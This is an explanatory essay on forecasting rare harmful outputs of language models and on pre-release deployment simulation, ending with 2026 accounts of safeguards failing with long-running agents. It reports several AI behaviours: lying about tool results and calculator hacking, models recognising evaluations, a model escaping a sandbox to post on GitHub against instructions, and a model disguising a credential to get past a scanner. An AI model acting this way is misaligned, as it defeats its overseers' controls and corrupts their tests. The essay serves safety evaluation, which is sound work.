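Anthropic's testers sent 198,000 queries to its newest classifier system, which is a large test by the field's standards but very little traffic for a popular chatbot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. They calculate that at a million queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would happen about once a day. A safety test of a thousand queries would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

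### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of queries, and a tester draws n queries independently from the same traffic. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

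p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures gives a bound of 0.3%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in 10 million queries. To lower the bound to one in ten million, a tester would need 30 million queries without a failure. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

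The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but a test of this size that finds no failures can't distinguish a safe model from one that will fail thousands of times. To do better without running millions of queries, a tester has to learn more from each query than whether the answer was harmful.

### Elicitation probability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two queries in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in ten and the other one in a billion.

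If a model receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The largest probabilities often account for most of this risk. Suppose 99,999 out of 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the last has a probability of 2%. Together, the 99,999 contribute an expected 0.0001 harmful answers, while the last contributes 0.02, which is 200 times as much. A small test will probably not include that last query, so the developer has to estimate the highest probability likely to occur in a larger set.

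Small probabilities can add up across many queries. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single query reliably produces a harmful answer, so they forecast both the total risk and the highest probability for any single query.

### Extending a straight line

The method starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so a forecast score always converts back into a probability below 100%.

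The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries that score above ψ shrinks exponentially as ψ rises, so the logarithm of that share, S, follows a straight line:

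ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

In a set of n queries, a developer can expect about one in the top 1/n. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst query:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score. To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities in a small test set, fit a and b to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to the number of queries they expect in use.

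This invented example uses only two of the ten points. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million, which marks the top 1% of queries, and the highest is one in 10,000, which marks the top 0.1%.

| Number of queries | Highest probability to expect | As a power of ten | Basis |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
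| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ | Forecast |
| 10,000,000 | 16% | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁹ | Forecast |

Adding a constant to the score is the same as multiplying the exponent by a constant. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the two measured points, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet the forecast for 10 million queries includes a query that produces a failure about one time in six.

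The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. If the highest of the 1,000 probabilities had been three in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.1% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points makes any single query less influential, but ten is still a very small sample.

The theory also doesn't establish that the tail is a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. They suggest that looking for the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only experiments can show whether it works.

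### How large the errors were

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers then measured the probability that each of four models (two Claude models and their untuned base versions) would respond with one fixed sentence of harmful information. They calculated this from the model's word probabilities, without generating any answers. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

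The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. For the second row, the researchers used the probability of a single key word in the harmful sentence.

| Forecast | Error with straight line | Error with bell curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
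| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The straight line was the better method. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and an underestimate gives the developer false confidence.

An average error of a factor of 47 is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the others must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecasts improved with more test data, and 86% were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000.

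A fixed sentence also poorly represents the many ways a model could give harmful help. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 if they had used the highest probability in the test set as the forecast. But the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries, and 100 answers are too few to measure probabilities far below 1%, so the highest probabilities were already large and had less room to increase.

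The method also worked reasonably well without hostile users. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases a developer would most want to forecast, where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

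None of these forecasts extended beyond about 1,000 times the number of test queries, because checking a forecast means running the larger set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries. In the main experiment, the error did not visibly grow with distance. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of 19 at 10,000 queries and 16 at 90,000. But ten billion queries is about 100,000 times more than 90,000, and nobody has checked a forecast at that distance.

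### Asking the same question a hundred times

Most safety benchmarks still sample only one or a few answers per query. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three answers, but only a 37% chance in a hundred. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared sampling a few answers with sampling many, using four models and about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. The tests ran at temperature zero, the setting at which a model's word choices are least random.

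With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With a hundred answers per prompt, every model failed on some prompts that had looked safe with three. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time, and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B did so 1.3% of the time. Broadwater multiplies these rates by query volume to get about 5,400 and 1,300 incidents per 100,000 queries.

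The numbers depend heavily on what counts as a failure. If answers that should have been refusals also count, Gemma's rate is 11 times GPT-OSS-20B's instead of 4 times. If gibberish counts too, the ratio drops to 2.5. The incident counts apply only to traffic made up entirely of safety and security prompts like the ones in the test.

Repeating a prompt measures its failure rate well but provides little information about other prompts. A hundred clean answers to one prompt put an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. If all 90 prompts had been clean, the rule of three would still have allowed about 3% of similar prompts to be vulnerable, however many times the tester repeated each one. The 9,000 answers per model are therefore not equivalent to 9,000 independent queries. Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, which is enough to measure failure rates of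 several percent but not rates of one in a million.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. With random sampling turned off, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed with more sampling. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

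A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes add up over many samples as a grader's do over a long conversation. If the judge marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error.

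Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is too expensive for routine use, so they use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one:

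estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the unsafe model. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

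The unsafe version has to stay fairly close to the original. If the researchers alter it too strongly, it produces harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and a few answers with large weights then dominate the estimate. To avoid this, they mix the two models, or switch back to the original after the first few words, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimate. This method generally matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

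That comparison covers only probabilities that 10,000 direct samples can measure. Some of the published estimates are too small for direct sampling to confirm, including one of about five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on most commercial models. A developer could use it, as Angell and colleagues suggest, to replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' method with estimates for harmful answers in general.

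### When real queries differ from test queries

All these methods assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues met this condition by drawing both sets from the same 100,000 generated queries. In practice, users find new applications for a model, and their habits change. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is of a kind that causes a failure 1% of the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no queries of this kind, in which case a forecast based on its ten highest scores would not account for them. Yet 10 million queries would include about 1,000 of them and produce about ten failures.

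Even small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective, and the probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every "unseen" request had close variants in the set they used for the prediction. They also used the measured distribution directly instead of extending its tail, so their calculation can't predict a risk higher than any in the first set. This test is much easier than forecasting for new users with new kinds of request.

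Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they estimate how often models produce runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens. They start with 1,000 machine-generated prompts, keep the 100 that produce the longest answers, and generate variations of them that produce answers at least as long. Each time they repeat this, they reach rarer failures and multiply the estimated probability by a tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting, a third of the prompts in the fourth set produced runaway answers, so the estimate was about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries and required no access to the model's internals.

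When Eshra and colleagues used a different language model to generate the prompts, the estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of a runaway answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

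Jones and colleagues suggest addressing this problem by building test sets from past usage or a small beta test. This helps with differences between artificial and real queries, but not with changes over time. OpenAI has tried a related approach that replays real conversations, although Eshra and colleagues note that it also loses precision when failures are rare enough.

### Unstable tails and opponents who learn

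A straight-line forecast also fails if the tail changes shape beyond the test data. The ten highest scores may all come from one type of query, while a rarer and more dangerous type appears only in larger samples. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Averaging their forecasts over many test sets reduced the error in the share of dangerous queries from a factor of 6 to about 2.4, but a developer usually has only one test set. The published forecasts also lack uncertainty ranges. Jones and colleagues propose adding them, checking which type of extreme-value distribution fits best, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment. A developer who kept the forecast updated could see the highest elicitation probability rising before the first harmful answer appeared. Any change to the model or its safeguards can alter the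 tail, so the developer would have to measure it again.

An attacker's queries violate the assumption that queries arrive at random. In the invented example, the forecast for 10 million queries included one with a 16% chance of getting a harmful answer. If queries arrive at random, that one appears about once. An attacker who finds it can send it ten times, for an 83% chance of at least one harmful answer, or publish it for others to use. Attackers can find it without sending millions of random queries, by keeping whatever works slightly better and improving on it. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, 100 samples of each original request got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 11% of requests, compared with 61% when using the most dangerous of the 25 rewrites.

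Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt, and leave adaptive ones to later research. They also point out that a deliberate search for failures can turn up ones too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A developer can use forecasts to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a failure by accident, but still needs red teaming to find out what a determined attacker can do.

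## OpenAI's deployment simulation: predicting a model's conduct before release

Forecasts of rare failures go wrong when the test queries differ from those users send. To reduce that difference, OpenAI tests new models before release on real ChatGPT conversations. Its researchers replay each conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and use it to predict how often a model will misbehave after release.

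The method tests the model's own conduct, including the refusals it learned in training, but not the separate classifiers and monitors around the model. A developer can use the method to estimate how often refusal training will fail on ordinary traffic, and therefore how much the other safeguards will have to catch.

### Five steps from old conversations to a checked forecast

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
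2. The unreleased model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list and fix the instructions for the AI grader that counts each kind. They record the share of replies showing each behaviour as the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

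Suppose a user asked the old model for a running plan, then mentioned knee pain, then asked about doubling a dose of painkillers. The new model receives the conversation up to the last question, including the old model's earlier answers, and answers only that question. The user cannot respond, so the simulation doesn't show how the conversation would have developed with the new model or how an attacker would have adapted to its answers. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

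The last step compares the forecast with the graders' counts, which may differ from the true amount of misbehaviour. If a grader missed half of all bad replies both before and after release, the forecast could still look perfect. False alarms also matter because the rates are so low. For GPT-5.4, the graders found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. One false alarm in every 50,000 replies would account for more than half of that.

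### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to those uses.

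The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine covered misleading conduct, such as inventing web search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, which means they recorded the predictions and the scoring rules before looking at the outcomes:

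- The simulation would predict rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist.
- It would also predict them better than OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which reuse real prompts that earlier models answered badly. To turn those test scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

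The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic, filed revised forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They therefore made the revised forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but finished them only after the release.

The results were consistent with the third hypothesis. In about 700,000 real replies, a behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of behaviour. But this reasoning assumes that the audit notices every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does.

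The main evidence comes from calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release and concluded that their audit would have found this behaviour before the release. Calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the releases they studied, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find a rare one.

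### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict if a problem would grow or shrink in a new release. They looked at categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. When they included categories that the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

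There are only 13 cases, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Three of the hard prompts' six errors also concern a single category, extremist content. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation correctly predicted 9 of the remaining 10 cases and the hard prompts 7. Still, the extremism results show a weakness of hard-prompt tests, which cannot reveal a change once every model passes.

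A similar problem affected the forecasts for help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts in this category, and the fitted line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

Assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one requires no simulation at all, and it proved hard to beat. The preregistered comparison scored a forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N replies show the behaviour, the score is

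−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

This scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and extremist content by a factor of 3.5, but the first error added about 40 times as much to its score because fabricated facts were far more common. A developer who worries mainly about rare, severe content might reasonably choose another rule.

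After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found two mistakes in the comparison figures. Correcting these mistakes made both rival methods look better. The table gives the p-values at each stage. A small value is evidence that the simulation was better.

| Forecasts | Against previous rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
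| Revised, with later corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts filed before release did not significantly beat either alternative at the usual 0.05 level. Williams and colleagues say the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any method that gets the rough order right will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

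OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's also gives a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, its prediction was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. It was closer in 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. The first comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because selecting categories that changed this much guarantees that the previous rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change that much.

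The following rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

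The forecast for lying about tool results is the best argument for the method. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer could not have predicted this increase from the old rates, but with the forecast could have delayed the release or trained the behaviour out.

### The forecast that was off by a factor of 21

The simulation's largest error was in predicting calculator hacking. It predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, which would have looked like a successful repair, but the rate more than tripled. In 10 million replies, a developer would have expected 170 cases but seen about 3,500. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

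They considered two possible causes. The replay environment may differ from the real product, for example in how its tools respond. Or people may use the new model differently, so that the old conversations no longer represent the new ones. To separate these, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations as well as on openings from GPT-5.2's. If A is the rate with GPT-5.2's openings, B the rate with GPT-5.4's own openings, and C the real rate, then

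A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A/B measures the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and the environment are the same in both runs. B/C measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel, so if the old openings halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on, and they have since fixed this.

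This is encouraging, because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict what users will do. If the distortion is stable, a developer could also measure it by replaying the old model on its own conversations, then adjust the forecast for the new one. But the factor of 2.5 comes from one pair of similar models. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

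Usage also changes between releases. For many categories, the rate of misbehaviour changed more from week to week under a single model than when OpenAI replaced that model. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this weekly variation. The researchers had sampled conversations over long periods to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

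### Why a test that looks like a test is weak evidence

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of tasks when it thinks the task is real and in 0.01% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of the test tasks, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.02%.

If the model mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use is about 0.95%, nearly 50 times higher. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, therefore threatens any test of its conduct.

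Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The conventional tests included coding tasks, mathematics exams and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. They were often recognizable from exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

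OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations. This is close to the rate for real ones, as expected when users wrote the prompts.

A detector that reads a finished transcript and answers a direct question may notice things the tested model missed while working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for two signs of awareness. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends), 1.2% to 26.8% of cases contained explicit reasoning that the model was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded, which researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

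These counts don't measure how much noticing a test improved the model's behavior. But the monitors judged that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations, which makes high scores on alignment tests harder to trust. Both counts would miss a model that noticed a test but didn't mention it in its written reasoning.

Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspect a test even in real use. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* thinks that simulations without simulated tools show less test awareness than real use because they contain fewer such surprises. If so, a flaw in the simulations accounts for some of their low awareness.

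### Simulated tools for agents

Researchers can replay a chat from its text, but an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. Researchers also cannot safely give an unreleased model access to live systems.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to run a program, for example, the simulator writes the output that the agent would have seen. The researchers gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed no outside connection, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the real output.

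OpenAI tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the additional information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. A different judge might do better. The researchers had also improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds.

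Convincing tool output doesn't guarantee accurate rates of misbehaviour, so the researchers checked the rates separately by simulating GPT-5.4's own sessions. The simulated rates matched the real ones, but only just within the margin of error. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misaligned behaviour than for GPT-5.4 in most categories. The original session record is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so the simulation may be least reliable when the new model does something unexpected.

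The digital bank Nubank also tests its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that engineers can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. These tests revealed failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. The bank invents the responses of any tool that stores or changes data, so the simulation cannot show delays, lasting changes to the bank's records, or other side effects of the agent's actions. For example, an agent could pass by sending a correctly written refund request even if the real system would have paid the customer twice.

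### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs that Anthropic had used to set its classifiers' thresholds. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, when it ran on much older models.

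Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, so they are of some use to an auditor with no other data.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which the graders had used to judge misleading conduct. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Access to the reasoning may matter more for some behaviours than others. A grader can spot a claim to have visited Paris from the reply alone, but may need the reasoning to tell whether a false statement was deliberate.

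The researchers suggest using public conversations, such as those in WildChat, to compare models from different developers. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, though, so it may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other developers' models. Nobody has shown that similar public data would work for agents.

### Rare failures and later system cards

A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. In practice, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

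Williams and colleagues propose simulating more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling, much as importance sampling does. This would not help if the danger comes from a new ability that no old conversation calls for. If last year's model could not send payments, its conversations contain few requests that would reveal how the new model handles money. OpenAI therefore still uses red teaming and targeted tests alongside simulation.

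OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. This comparison is less vulnerable to flaws in the simulation than a forecast of the exact rate, because flaws that affect both models equally cancel out. But the flaws may not cancel out, since the calculator-hacking forecast was wrong even about the direction of the change.

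The same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra behaves better or that its misconduct is harder to detect. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation. However, the company amended the card six days after release to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should also consider evaluation awareness.

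That problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he regards similar alignment scores for the two models as a decline. The argument is strongest for tests that a model can easily recognise. Replayed conversations may avoid some of the problem, but the close match between real and simulated traffic was measured on GPT-5.2, and developers would need to measure it again for each new model.

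OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, would work inside OpenAI to examine how well its internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They planned to publish their conclusions.

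## Sandboxes and monitors that failed with long-running agents in 2026

OpenAI's simulations start from work that an earlier model has already done, so they are least reliable for a model that works in a new way. In 2026, developers began using agents that work on one task for hours or days, taking thousands of actions without human intervention. Several safeguards that had been good enough for earlier models failed with these agents, in everyday use inside OpenAI and in the test environments that developers relied on to contain them.

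### A model that kept trying

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave employees limited, monitored access to a model trained to work on hard problems for very long periods. The model had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around the restriction.

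In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, so the sandbox's good record partly reflected how soon they stopped trying. A half-hour test would not have revealed the weakness. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

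In another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and got it through. It told the user that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. Anyone reading the whole session would have noticed, but the scanner checked only one action at a time.

The pre-release tests had not captured failures like these, and many of the safeguards also judged each action separately. For example, a user might tell an agent not to contact a client. The agent then drafts a message, saves it in a shared folder, and gives the client access to the folder, which automatically notifies the client. A safeguard might reasonably allow each of these actions, although together they do what the user had forbidden.

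### The pause and the replay

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

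OpenAI says that better results on the tests derived from incidents also led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures. This is plausible because the tests resemble the long sessions that employees run. But they can include only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

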